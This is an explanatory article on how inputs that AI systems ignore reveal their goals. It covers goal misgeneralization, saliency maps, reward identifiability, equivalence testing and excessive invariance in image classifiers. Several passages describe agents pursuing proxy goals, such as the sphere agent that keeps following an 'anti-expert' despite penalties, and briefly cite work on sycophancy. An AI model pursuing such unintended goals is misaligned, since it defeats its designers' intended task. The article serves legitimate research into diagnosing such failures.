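# What AI systems learn to ignore, and what it reveals about their goals

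## Ignored inputs, saliency maps and goals

A trained AI system usually gives the same output for many different inputs. For example, a program that labels photographs should answer "cat" whether the cat is on the left or the right of the picture. Machine learning researchers call it *invariance* when a given change to the input leaves the output the same, and *sensitivity* when the output changes. Designers often want invariance, but if the change should have affected the output, the system may be doing a different task from the one they intended.

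*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with this problem. The agent moves through a simulated space full of obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in the right order. The order is random in each episode, so the agent cannot memorize it. It gets a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for reaching a wrong sphere, and it observes its past rewards. During training, a second bot in the same space, the "expert", often visits the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the expert and typically got the order right on the first try.

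Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. An agent pursuing the correct order would follow this bot for a sphere or two, observe a penalty and start exploring on its own. The trained agent kept following as the penalties accumulated, though it still steered around the obstacles competently. The reward in training had been correct throughout, since the agent was never rewarded for following anyone. The agent changed its route when its partner did but not when it was penalized, which showed that it wasn't pursuing the correct order.

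### Policies, reward models and goals

An agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A game-playing policy, for example, takes in pixels and outputs button presses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward.

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula, so developers train a *reward model* to score outputs. They then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Shah and colleagues sketch how this could work for a coding assistant. Programmers would compare pairs of proposed code changes, and developers would train the reward model on those comparisons, then train the assistant on the reward model's scores. A reward model has inputs, such as a question and a proposed answer, so its score too can be invariant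 to something that should affect it.

The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the system to achieve. The *behavioral objective* is the goal that the system's actions appear to pursue, whether or not anyone intended it. The second term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which uses R for the training reward and R′ for the different reward that the agent appears to optimize in a new environment. For the sphere agent, R rewards the correct order and R′ would reward staying with the partner. As long as the partner is an expert, both rewards favor the same route, so we can't tell from a high training score which one the agent is pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the general condition for goal misgeneralization, which is that a proxy goal encourages much the same behavior as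 the intended goal in the training environment but not in new ones.

Researchers call the resulting failure *goal misgeneralization*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from *goal misspecification*, in which developers give the system an imperfect goal, and notes that one system can have both problems. A policy trained on a faulty reward model's scores has a misspecified goal, even if it learns exactly what those scores reward.

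A behavioral objective describes how a system behaves. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or want to reach it, and it allows several goals to fit the same behavior. How much an ignored input can prove about a system's goals is therefore a separate question.

### Two sorts of edit, four results

Researchers can look for such failures by editing the input and observing the output. A *task-preserving edit* does not change which output or action is correct, while a *task-changing edit* does.

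Liu, Yang and Lei (2026), in *One Word, Different Action*, formalize this for robots that take instructions in words. They hold the physical scene s fixed, vary only the instruction x, and write a\*(x, s) for the correct action. A new wording x⁺ preserves the task if a\*(x⁺, s) = a\*(x, s), and a new wording x⁻ changes it if a\*(x⁻, s) ≠ a\*(x, s). For example, "inspect the red box before the blue box" and "inspect the blue box after the red box" call for the same movements. Replacing "before" with "after" in the first instruction changes only one word, but the robot should then inspect the boxes in the opposite order.

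The output can change or stay the same after either sort of edit, which gives four cases:

| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Task-preserving edit** | Failure: excessive sensitivity | Correct invariance |
| **Task-changing edit** | Correct sensitivity, if the new output is the right one | Failure: excessive invariance |

*Excessive sensitivity* is reacting to what should not matter. The best-known example is a classifier that labels an image differently after a few pixels are slightly altered, although a person would not. *Excessive invariance* is not reacting to what should matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines both using an *oracle* O, a function that returns the right label for any input (in practice, a human judge). Let G(x) be the classifier's answer to an input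 x, and let x′ be the edited input. Excessive sensitivity means that G(x′) ≠ G(x) although O(x′) = O(x). Excessive invariance means that G(x′) = G(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

An unchanged output is a success in one row of the table and a failure in the other. Which row applies depends on the oracle, which in turn depends on what we take the task to be. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin that an agent should collect normally lies at the end of the level. Moving the coin is a task-changing edit if the task is to get the coin, but a task-preserving one if the task is to reach the end of the level. An agent that ignores the move and runs to the end is behaving correctly for the wrong task, which is why an ignored change can be evidence about goals.

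A fair test needs both rows. Jacobsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. It is perfectly robust in the usual sense, because no alteration can change its answer, but it is useless. A system that changed its answer after every edit would be fully sensitive but not robust. Even in the "correct sensitivity" cell, an output can change and still be wrong, so Liu and colleagues credit a model with sensitivity only if it acts correctly on both the original and the altered instruction.

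### How to compute a saliency map

The more common tool for finding out what a network uses is the *saliency map*, which gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part influenced the output. An image typically gets one score per pixel, displayed as a heat map. Text gets one score per token, a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* sorts the methods into those that compute gradients and those that alter parts of the input. Some researchers also use attention weights with language models.

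Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed one of the first gradient maps for deep image classifiers. They start from a linear model, which scores a class by multiplying each pixel value by a fixed weight and adding the results. The size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. To make the map, they run the image through the network, compute the derivative of one class's score for every pixel in a single backward pass, and keep the absolute values. For a color image, they keep the largest value among each pixel's color channels.

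A toy cat detector with three features makes this concrete. Let e stand for ear shape, t for fur texture and w for the brightness of a watermark in the corner of the picture. The watermark comes from Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an online explainer from 2022 about a classifier whose training photographs of cats all carried one. The numbers are invented. Let the score be

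S = 0.5e + 2t² + 3·min(w, 1)

and let the detector answer "cat" whenever S is above 2. For a picture with e = 1, t = 0.5 and w = 2, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4, so the answer is "cat". The derivative with respect to e is 0.5. With respect to t it is 4t, which equals 2 here. With respect to w it is 0, because min(w, 1) stays at 1 when w moves a little above or below 2. The gradient map therefore ranks fur texture first and gives the watermark no importance whatever, although the watermark supplies three quarters of the score. The name for this is *gradient saturation*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state it generally: a feature can change the prediction a great deal and still get a gradient near zero, wherever the function is locally flat.

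*Occlusion* avoids that particular trap by covering up part of the input. *Grad-CAM* (2016) gives the steps. Mask one region of the image, run the masked image through the network, subtract the new class score from the original one, and store the difference at that location. Then move the mask and repeat. The size of the mask is a judgment call, and of the sizes from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels that the paper compares, it recommends 35×35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. In the toy detector, "masking" a feature means setting it to zero:

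| Feature | Value | Gradient score | Drop in S when masked | Answer when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | "cat" (S = 3.5) |
| Fur texture | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | "cat" (S = 3.5) |
| Watermark | 2 | 0 | 3 | "not a cat" (S = 1) |

Occlusion covers one region at a time, as Google PAIR notes, so it also misses what would happen if several disappeared together. If either of two cues is enough for the answer, covering one may change nothing. SHAP, a widely used perturbation method, deals with this by masking many combinations of features and averaging what each feature adds. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, so SHAP generally has to sample the combinations.

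*Integrated Gradients* handles flat spots by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. In the toy example, with a baseline of all zeros, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 3, which sum to the full score of 4. The result depends on the baseline, which somebody has to choose. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each feature gets 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0), but x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1 with the baseline (1, 0). Both results are valid because the two baselines set up different comparisons.

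These methods also work on text, with small changes. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, gradient methods work on the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Masking methods hide tokens instead of pixels, which takes a lot of computation for long texts.

Attention scores come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In each layer, a transformer updates its representation of every token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, explain why a large weight is an unreliable sign of importance. The mixing compounds from layer to layer, so a weight in a late layer applies to a blend of many tokens rather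 than to one word of the input. Their method, *attention rollout*, traces the blend back to the input. For each layer, it takes the matrix of attention weights, adds the identity matrix to account for information that carries over unchanged, and halves the sum. It then multiplies the results across all layers. This estimates where information came from, which is not quite the same as its effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly identical predictions.

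### Influence on a score, and changes that make no difference

A gradient map shows how fast the score for a class would change if each pixel changed very slightly. An occlusion map shows how far the score would fall if each patch were removed. Both cover only one input and one numerical score. To find which changes leave the output the same, an investigator instead picks a change that is meaningful for the task (another animal in the photograph, a different instruction, a run of penalties), makes it in full, and checks whether the final answer or action differs.

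The two approaches give different results in the toy detector. Setting both e and t to zero removes the cat entirely but leaves the watermark. The score is then 3 and the answer is still "cat", so this single edit reveals an excessive invariance. The gradient map for the original picture gives positive scores to the ears and the fur, even though removing both leaves the answer unchanged, and gives zero to the watermark, which decides the answer. The occlusion map does better because it singles out the watermark. But it also gives the ears and the fur positive scores, and a reader who did not know the formula and the threshold could not tell from the map that the answer would stay the same without them. So neither a positive score nor a zero shows whether removing a feature would change the answer.

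Saliency maps also have no ground truth to be checked against. A bright patch over a coin is consistent with an agent that heads for coins or one that steers around them. Google PAIR adds that the maps are poor at highlighting what is missing from an input, which is a problem when the output depends on something being absent.

A saliency map, however, covers every part of the input at once, and nobody needs a theory of what is wrong before computing one. An edit tests only the change that somebody thought of making. If Shah and colleagues had never tried an anti-expert, their agent would still have looked like a success. This breadth is an advantage if people can read the maps correctly, but there are reasons to doubt that they can. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that researchers who apply saliency maps to agents typically make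 them for a single agent at a few moments and then interpret them by eye. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the highlighted features are the informative ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, without strong extra assumptions, common methods cannot guarantee that a user will do better than random guessing when predicting how a model behaves on changed inputs.

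Knowing what a system ignores might expose a wrong goal better than a saliency map does in two ways. It might reveal a fault that the map misses, or it might help an investigator who does not yet suspect what the fault is. A method that is good at one may be bad at the other.

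## What an ignored input does and does not show about a goal

A short argument shows how an unchanged action can rule out a goal. Fix a goal R, and for any situation s let B(s) be the set of actions that are best for R, counting later consequences as well as immediate ones. Take two situations, s and s′, whose best actions have nothing in common:

B(s) ∩ B(s′) = ∅

Suppose no action is best for R in both s and s′. A policy π that picks the same action in both situations is then not optimal for R in at least one of them. Picking actions at random doesn't avoid this. If π uses the same probabilities in both situations, its chances of picking a best action in s and in s′ add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it fails to pick a best action at least half the time.

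Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, use the same condition in reverse, to find what an agent can safely ignore. A variable is *policy irrelevant* in a situation if some single action is optimal for every value the variable could take, with everything else held fixed. In their simulated taxi task, an agent on a 5×5 grid picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. Before the pickup, the best move never depends on the destination, so the taxi can ignore it and still act optimally. With the passenger on board, the destination matters on every square except four at the bottom of the grid, where driving north is always an optimal move. Changing the destination therefore tests the taxi's goal only in some situations, and an investigator has to work out which ones before interpreting the result.

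Trained agents are rarely optimal for anything, so showing that an agent is not optimal for R does not show that it is not pursuing R. A chess player who blunders is still trying to win. To conclude that the agent is not pursuing R, ignoring the change must lose it a lot of reward under R, and it must be competent enough elsewhere that a blunder is an unlikely explanation. The agent that followed the anti-expert met both conditions, since it kept receiving penalties while steering around obstacles without trouble. When ignoring the change loses little reward, doing so may be a sensible simplification. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) gives bounds on how much reward an agent loses by treating nearly equivalent situations as one.

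### Why the test cannot name the real goal

Ruling out one goal leaves every other goal that fits the behavior. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward function from unlimited data. Even if the observer has a full description of an optimal policy that takes every optimal action some of the time, the reward function could still be any of the many that make the same actions optimal in every state.

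*Potential shaping* is a simple way to change a reward function without changing which actions are best. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward. Along any route the added terms cancel, apart from −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. The original and shaped reward functions can therefore look very different. A constant reward is a more extreme case, because every policy is optimal for it and so no ignored input can rule it out.

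Recordings of an agent's behavior leave its reward even more ambiguous, because they hardly constrain the reward in states the agent never reached. This is a good reason to edit inputs, since an edit can put the agent in states it would not ordinarily reach. Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity. They also prove that a reward inferred from an agent's policy in one environment may not transfer to another where some actions have different consequences. For those actions, the inferred reward can imply any values in the new environment and still fit the original data perfectly. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads.

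These theorems also assume that the agent is optimal, or departs from optimal behavior in a known way. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), on methods that infer rewards from behavior, notes that the standard models of how goals produce actions are wrong in most applications. An agent that ignores a warning may not value what the warning protects, or may value it but be bad at acting on that value. Judging by its title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle such cases either.

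### Variables that matter to the goal but not to the action

An agent can also ignore something that its goal depends on and still act perfectly. Walsh, Li and Littman summarize their 2006 theory of state abstraction in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step.) The theory describes five ways of grouping situations. The strictest keeps two situations apart if they differ in their immediate rewards or in what happens next. The second keeps them apart if any action has a different long-run value under some policy, and the third does so only if the values differ under the best policy. The fourth preserves only the best action and its value, and the loosest preserves only the best action.

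In one example, the states of a grid world have a horizontal position X, a vertical position Y, a color and a counter. An agent needs X, Y and the color to know the value of every action, X and Y to know the best action and its value, and only X to know just the best action. So an agent that pursues the goal perfectly could ignore an edit to Y, even though Y affects how well it can do. It may also have needed Y while it was learning, because a learner that sees only X can settle on a worse policy.

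*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) names different ways a variable can matter. A variable has *value of information* if an agent could do better by observing it before deciding, and *value of control* if the agent could do better by setting it. There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would, in some circumstances, change the decision. An ignored variable is evidence of a wrong goal only if there is a response incentive on it.

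Their example is a model that predicts university applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the imagined cohort, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. Race has no value of information, because knowing it would not improve the predictions once the model knows the school. But there is a response incentive on race, because a change of race would change the school and therefore the prediction. If the designers withhold the high school but keep accuracy as the goal, race gains value of information, because knowing it would now improve the predictions, and the response incentive disappears, because the model can no longer respond to race.

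The definition of a response also makes it hard to prove that a policy never responds to an input, because an investigator would have to try every change to that input in every circumstance. A test in which the policy ignores one edit shows only that it ignored that edit in that circumstance.

### A delivery robot that ignores a "fragile" label

An invented robot delivers parcels by a fast, bumpy route that takes 2 minutes or a slow, smooth one that takes 5. Every parcel has a label, "standard" or "fragile", and one in ten is fragile. Fragile parcels break half the time on the fast route, and nothing else ever breaks. The designers' goal awards 10 points for an intact delivery and subtracts 1 point per minute, which gives these average scores:

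| Parcel | Fast route | Slow route | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 5 | Fast |
| Fragile | 3 | 5 | Slow |

No route is best for both fragile and non-fragile parcels, so a robot that always takes the fast route is not optimal for this goal. It loses an average of 2 points on each fragile parcel.

Suppose the robot takes the fast route with three fragile parcels in a row. Consider three hypotheses: it values only speed; it values intact goods, as the designers do, and can read the label; or it values intact goods but cannot read the label. Under the third hypothesis, every parcel looks the same to the robot, so it should always take the fast route, which is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 points on average, against 5 for the slow one.

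To compare the hypotheses, assume that on each trip the robot takes the best route by its own values with probability 0.95 and the other route with probability 0.05. The likelihood of three fast trips is then 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 if the robot values speed, 0.05³ = 0.000125 if it values intact goods and reads the label, and 0.857 again if it values intact goods but cannot read the label. This behavior is 6,859 times less likely under the second hypothesis than under either of the others. The evidence does not favor either of those two over the other, and even a thousand more trips with fragile parcels would not change that.

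A different test separates them. The dispatcher radios that the next three parcels are glass, using a channel on which the robot already obeys messages about closed corridors. Suppose it now takes the slow route all three times:

| Hypothesis | Fast with 3 labeled parcels | Slow with 3 parcels after the radio message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values speed | 0.857 | 0.000125 | 0.000107 |
| Values intact goods | 0.000125 | 0.857 | 0.000107 |
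| Values intact goods, cannot read the label | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.735 |

The robot probably could not read the label. If it had also gone fast after the radio message, the evidence would have favored the explanation that it values speed by the same factor of 6,859. The closed-corridor messages are a *positive control*, a check that the system can perceive a change and respond to it. Without them, a robot with a broken radio would look just like one that values speed.

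Another test uses the value of information. If a robot that values intact goods could learn what the label says, it would average 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7 points instead of 7.5. It should therefore spend up to 12 seconds per parcel, equivalent to 0.2 points, at a scanner that transmits the label by radio, while a robot that values only speed should never stop there.

These likelihoods are probably too extreme, because they assume the robot's slips are independent. If a fault in the route planner causes the slips, the robot will make the same slip every time, and three parcels provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also covers only the explanations someone included.

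### Other explanations for an unchanged output

A system that ignores a label because it cannot read it has a perception problem. The usual way to check for this is to make a change of the same kind that should matter whatever the system's goal is, such as adding a label in the same print that marks a route as closed. Researchers with access to a network's internals can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tests whether the internal activations contain the information. A successful probe shows that they do, though the information may have no effect on the output.

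The robot might detect the label but treat it as unreliable. If only a fraction c of "fragile" labels have been right in its experience, the fast route is worth 8 − 5c points with a labeled parcel, which is more than the alternative's 5 points whenever c is below 0.6. So even a robot that values intact goods as its designers do would ignore labels that are right only half the time. Investigators can control for this by varying the label's reliability or by supplying the same fact through a more reliable source. They can also ask a language model what it takes to be true, but its answer may not match its actions.

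Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study that mismatch in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, through 200 episodes of a text-based grid world where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated its beliefs about the current state from its activations and its values from its choices. They then calculated the average value each action lost compared with the best action in each state the model might have been in, and split this loss into two parts. The *belief–action gap* is the loss compared with the best single action given the model's uncertainty. The rest, the *value of perfect information*, is what the model could have gained by knowing the state before acting.

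In the delivery example, a robot that cannot read the label and goes fast has no belief–action gap, but perfect information would be worth 0.2 points to it. A robot that values intact goods, knows the parcel is fragile and goes fast anyway has a gap of 2 points and would gain nothing from perfect information. A robot that cares only about speed scores zero on both measures, judged by its own values. Researchers could tell the three robots apart if they could measure both quantities well.

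The measurements are still rough. Over 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues found an average gap of 0.467 when they forced the model to act at once and 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The actions became more consistent with the estimated beliefs, although those beliefs became vaguer. But the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterward, while guessing among the four directions would get about 25%. Some of the measured gap may be error in the inferred values.

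The researchers also questioned the model directly, and its answers are easier to interpret. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then chose that direction. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred action during its reasoning and found 161 occasions on which it switched from an optimal action to a worse one. On 66 of those occasions, it correctly answered all six questions about the current state. An agent can evidently have the relevant fact and still choose the wrong action, without any sign that it has a different goal.

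The simplest reason a system can't act on information is mechanical. If a robot's slow route is blocked, it will take the fast one whatever it values. Investigators should confirm that the system can produce the other output in the same situation as the test, for instance by ordering the robot to take the slow route. A system may be able to perform an action in one setting but not in another.

Sometimes the system doesn't need the edited input because the same information is available elsewhere. If fragile parcels also come in red boxes, the robot can ignore the label and still protect the goods. Jong and Stone point out that if a variable that always matters is duplicated, each copy becomes irrelevant given the other, although the pair together still matters. Experimenters can control for this by editing every copy together, but they need to know where the copies are.

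Ignored inputs can be hard to spot. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated participants who repeatedly choose among four options with drifting payoffs, and trained networks to predict each participant's next choice. In one condition, the choices depended only on past rewards and some random noise. A LLaMA language model trained on both choices and rewards had an average prediction loss of 0.392 (lower is better). Trained without the rewards, it had a loss of 0.475, still far below the 1.386 for random guessing. Participants tend to repeat rewarded choices, so their past choices carry much of the same information as the rewards.

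Finally, the score may already be at its limit. In the toy cat detector, for example, making the watermark brighter than 1 adds nothing to the score. The remedy is to start from an input where the score can move in both directions, and to record the score as well as the final answer. Xie had a related problem with simulated participants whose choices came from a randomly initialized network. Their choices were already almost pure chance, so replacing the rewards changed how predictable they were by only 0.00083. When choices are that close to chance, the test has little power to distinguish a faithful model from an unfaithful one.

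### Deleting, scrambling or replacing an input

Investigators can remove the robot's labels, shuffle them among the parcels or swap each one for its opposite. Even a robot that uses every label correctly would react differently to the three edits. Swapping would change its route every time, while shuffling would change it for only about 18% of parcels, because most would get another "standard" label. Removing a "standard" label would not change the route, since the fast route is still best for an unlabeled parcel, which has a one-in-ten chance of being fragile.

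Deleting the label can also mislead, because if every parcel in training had one, the robot may react to a bare parcel only because it is unfamiliar. The best edit for inferring goals is usually a realistic replacement that calls for a different action, because the formal argument only works if the two situations have no best action in common.

Xie shows how much the choice of edit can matter. Because the participants were simulated, Xie could apply the same edit to a trained network and to the known rule that had generated the choices. When choices depended only on rewards, giving each participant another participant's rewards raised the known rule's prediction loss by 2.060. Setting every reward to 50 raised it by 1.043, about half as much.

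Setting every reward to 50 removes information. The simulated participants start by valuing every option at 50, so the values never change and the rule spreads its probability evenly over the four options. That gives a loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the same as guessing. Substituting someone else's rewards is worse because it supplies false information. The rule then often gives 92.5% of the probability to the wrong option and only 2.5% to the one the participant chose, for a loss of 3.69 on that trial.

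Which edit raised the loss more depended on the trained network. For a small transformer, substituting another participant's rewards raised the loss by 0.094 and deleting the rewards raised it by 0.220. For LLaMA, the figures were 0.206 and 0.152. Deletion also raised the transformer's loss by 0.257 in a condition where rewards had no influence on the choices, so an investigator who relied on deletion would have wrongly concluded that the rewards mattered. Deletion shifts all the remaining tokens to new positions, which may explain the increase.

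Xie's larger point is that the test measures the network's own dependence on rewards, so a weak response gives no reason to think that the process it learned from ignored them too. In the main test, substituting other participants' rewards raised the known rule's loss by 2.067 but the transformer's by only 0.084, although the transformer had learned from choices driven by reward. Xie also edited recorded histories, in which the later choices stay the same. A live agent would go on to make different choices and see their results, as the sphere agent did when it met the anti-expert.

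### How to show that an edit had no effect

If the robot takes the fast route with all 25 fragile parcels, it might still respond to the label up to about 11% of the time, at 95% confidence. If its true chance of going slow is p and the trials are independent, the probability of never seeing it go slow is (1 − p)²⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.11. Lowering the 11% limit to 5% takes 59 trials without a response, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

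Whether 25 trials are enough depends on the claim. A competent robot that valued intact goods and could read the label should go slow nearly every time. An upper limit of 11% on how often this robot goes slow clearly rules that out. The claim that it never uses the label needs far more data.

Many outputs vary from run to run. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so its answer can change after an edit even if the edit had no effect. Investigators therefore need to rerun the unedited input as well. If the answer changes in 8% of those reruns and in 8% of the runs with the edit, there is no sign that the edit did anything.

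A statistical test that finds no significant difference isn't enough to show that there is none. The result is equally compatible with an effect too small for the study design to detect, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes. An *equivalence test* checks whether the effect is smaller than some margin δ. In the standard version, researchers declare equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −δ and +δ. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) adds that researchers should set the margin in advance, based on the intended use. It also warns that an average effect of zero can hide individual responses that cancel out. For example, if the label makes the robot slower with half the parcels and faster by the same amount with the rest, the average trip time won't change.

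*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For one model answering in free form, 196 test items were enough to show that a position effect lay within a preset margin of ±4.5 percentage points. A multiple-choice version had fewer items and a wider margin of ±15.2 points. The estimated effect fell inside that margin, but the test could rule out neither a real effect nor the absence of one, so the paper reports the result as unresolved.

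Very large samples create the opposite difficulty. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than eleven thousand paired trials, enough for a trivially small effect to be statistically significant. It reports the tightest margin its data support and leaves readers to judge whether an effect of that size matters. But margins calculated afterward support a narrower claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses them only to rule out larger effects, not to declare equivalence.

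The number of trials can also be misleading, because repeated trials are often not independent. The persona study took 195 measurements from only 75 prompts. If measurements from the same prompt merely repeat each other, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect grows by a factor of √(195/75) ≈ 1.6, from 0.335 to about 0.54 standard deviations. The paper concedes that its claimed limit of 0.4 is then no longer secure. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) used three runs per condition that differed only because of randomness on the server. The runs were so alike that a standard measure of effect size came out above 30, when 0.8 usually counts as large. The paper recommends comparing the conditions problem by problem across its 5,000 problems. By the same reasoning, 25 runs of one prompt provide a lot of evidence about that prompt but very little about others.

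An equivalence result also needs a positive control, a comparison in which the measurement does find a difference. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that use different methods to route each token through part of the network. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 in loss, but only five were with a margin of 0.02. As a check, the paper tested another design whose loss was 0.033 lower, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041, a difference the measurement could clearly detect. But the paper also reports results for a margin of 0.05, and this design would have counted as equivalent under that margin because the whole interval fits inside it.

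## Image classifiers that keep their answer when the object is changed

Excessive invariance is simplest to study in image classifiers, because they take one picture and return one label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built pictures of one object that a network scores exactly as it scores a picture of a different object.

### Swapping the part that the network doesn't use

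Most classifiers discard information at every layer, so their output isn't enough to reconstruct the picture. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an *invertible* network, in which every layer has an exact inverse. It can run backward from output to picture, so it has to output as many numbers as it takes in, which is 784 for a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels. Ten of these numbers, written z_s, are the *logits*, the raw scores for the ten possible digits, and the highest score decides the answer. The other 774, written z_n, have no effect on the answer.

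To make a test picture, the researchers ran picture A through the network and kept its z_s, then ran picture B through and kept its z_n. They joined the two and ran the network backward. The resulting picture has exactly A's logits, so the network gives it A's label with the same confidence, but it looked like B. If z_s held everything that identifies a digit, and z_n held only slant and thickness, the picture would have shown A's digit in B's handwriting.

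This happened on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where all 1,000 scores stayed the same. The network got 29.5% of ImageNet's validation pictures wrong, which puts it between two standard classifiers, ResNet-18 (30.4%) and ResNet-50 (24.7%). The researchers found the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet. Because it can't run backward, they adjusted the pixels of one picture over 3,000 steps until its logits nearly matched those of another.

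Any image classifier reduces many pixels to a few logits, so it has to give many pictures the same logits. If the classifier were perfect, pictures with the same logits would always show the same kind of object.

Each swapped picture shows excessive invariance when compared with A, because the object has changed and the network's answer has not. It also fits the description of an ordinary adversarial example, because it shows the same object as B but gets a different answer, which is excessive sensitivity. As Jacobsen and colleagues note, the difference between the two failures is which picture you start from. So the network is still responding to traces of A that people don't notice.

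### Why ordinary training allows this

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the *cross-entropy loss*, the usual measure of error in training a classifier. For each training picture, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If a network recognizes zebras by their stripes alone and gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, its loss is about 0.001, so also learning the shape of a zebra could lower the loss by at most that amount.

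The formal version uses mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much z reveals about the label y. An invertible network loses nothing about the picture x, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

Training increases the first term, the information in the logits. The second term is the information z_n adds once the logits are known. If the logits predict the label perfectly, the second term is zero, but z_n may still contain the label. With ten equally common digits, the label amounts to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and z_s and z_n can each contain all 3.3. They are then duplicates, like the delivery robot's red boxes and "fragile" labels, and the network can ignore one of them without losing accuracy until the two indicate different digits, as they do after the swap.

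To check, the researchers trained a second classifier on z_n alone. It misclassified 0.34% of MNIST test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% misclassified using the logits.

Their remedy trains the network against this second classifier, which learns to predict the label from z_n while the network learns to keep the label out of z_n and still get the logits right. The main classifier's error hardly changed, at 0.38%. When the researchers moved z_n gradually from one digit's values to another's, the style of the handwriting changed but the digit did not. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%. Guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90%, so z_n still held a good deal of information about the digit, though the researchers take the result to mean that it held little. Their theorem about the remedy assumes that z_n holds no information about the digit.

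They also tried the remedy on digits with a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but that the designers didn't want the system to use. In the training pictures, the position of one extra pixel identified the digit. The test pictures had no such pixel. With ordinary training, the invertible network made no errors on the training pictures but got 57.1% of the test pictures wrong. The remedy reduced this to 34.7%. With a background texture as the shortcut, it reduced the test error from 73.7% to 60.0%. Even with the remedy, the network still relied heavily on the shortcut.

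### How robustness to small changes can backfire

The swap can change a picture by any amount. Most research on adversarial examples allows only small changes, on the assumption that these leave the object recognizable. A common limit is that no pixel may change by more than ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Developers train a classifier to keep its answer for every change within the limit.

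In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns every pixel pure black or white, using a cutoff of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely pushes one across the cutoff, and the classifier is very robust to changes of that size. But a gray stroke with a brightness of 0.4 can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, and the classifier erases that stroke before classifying the digit.

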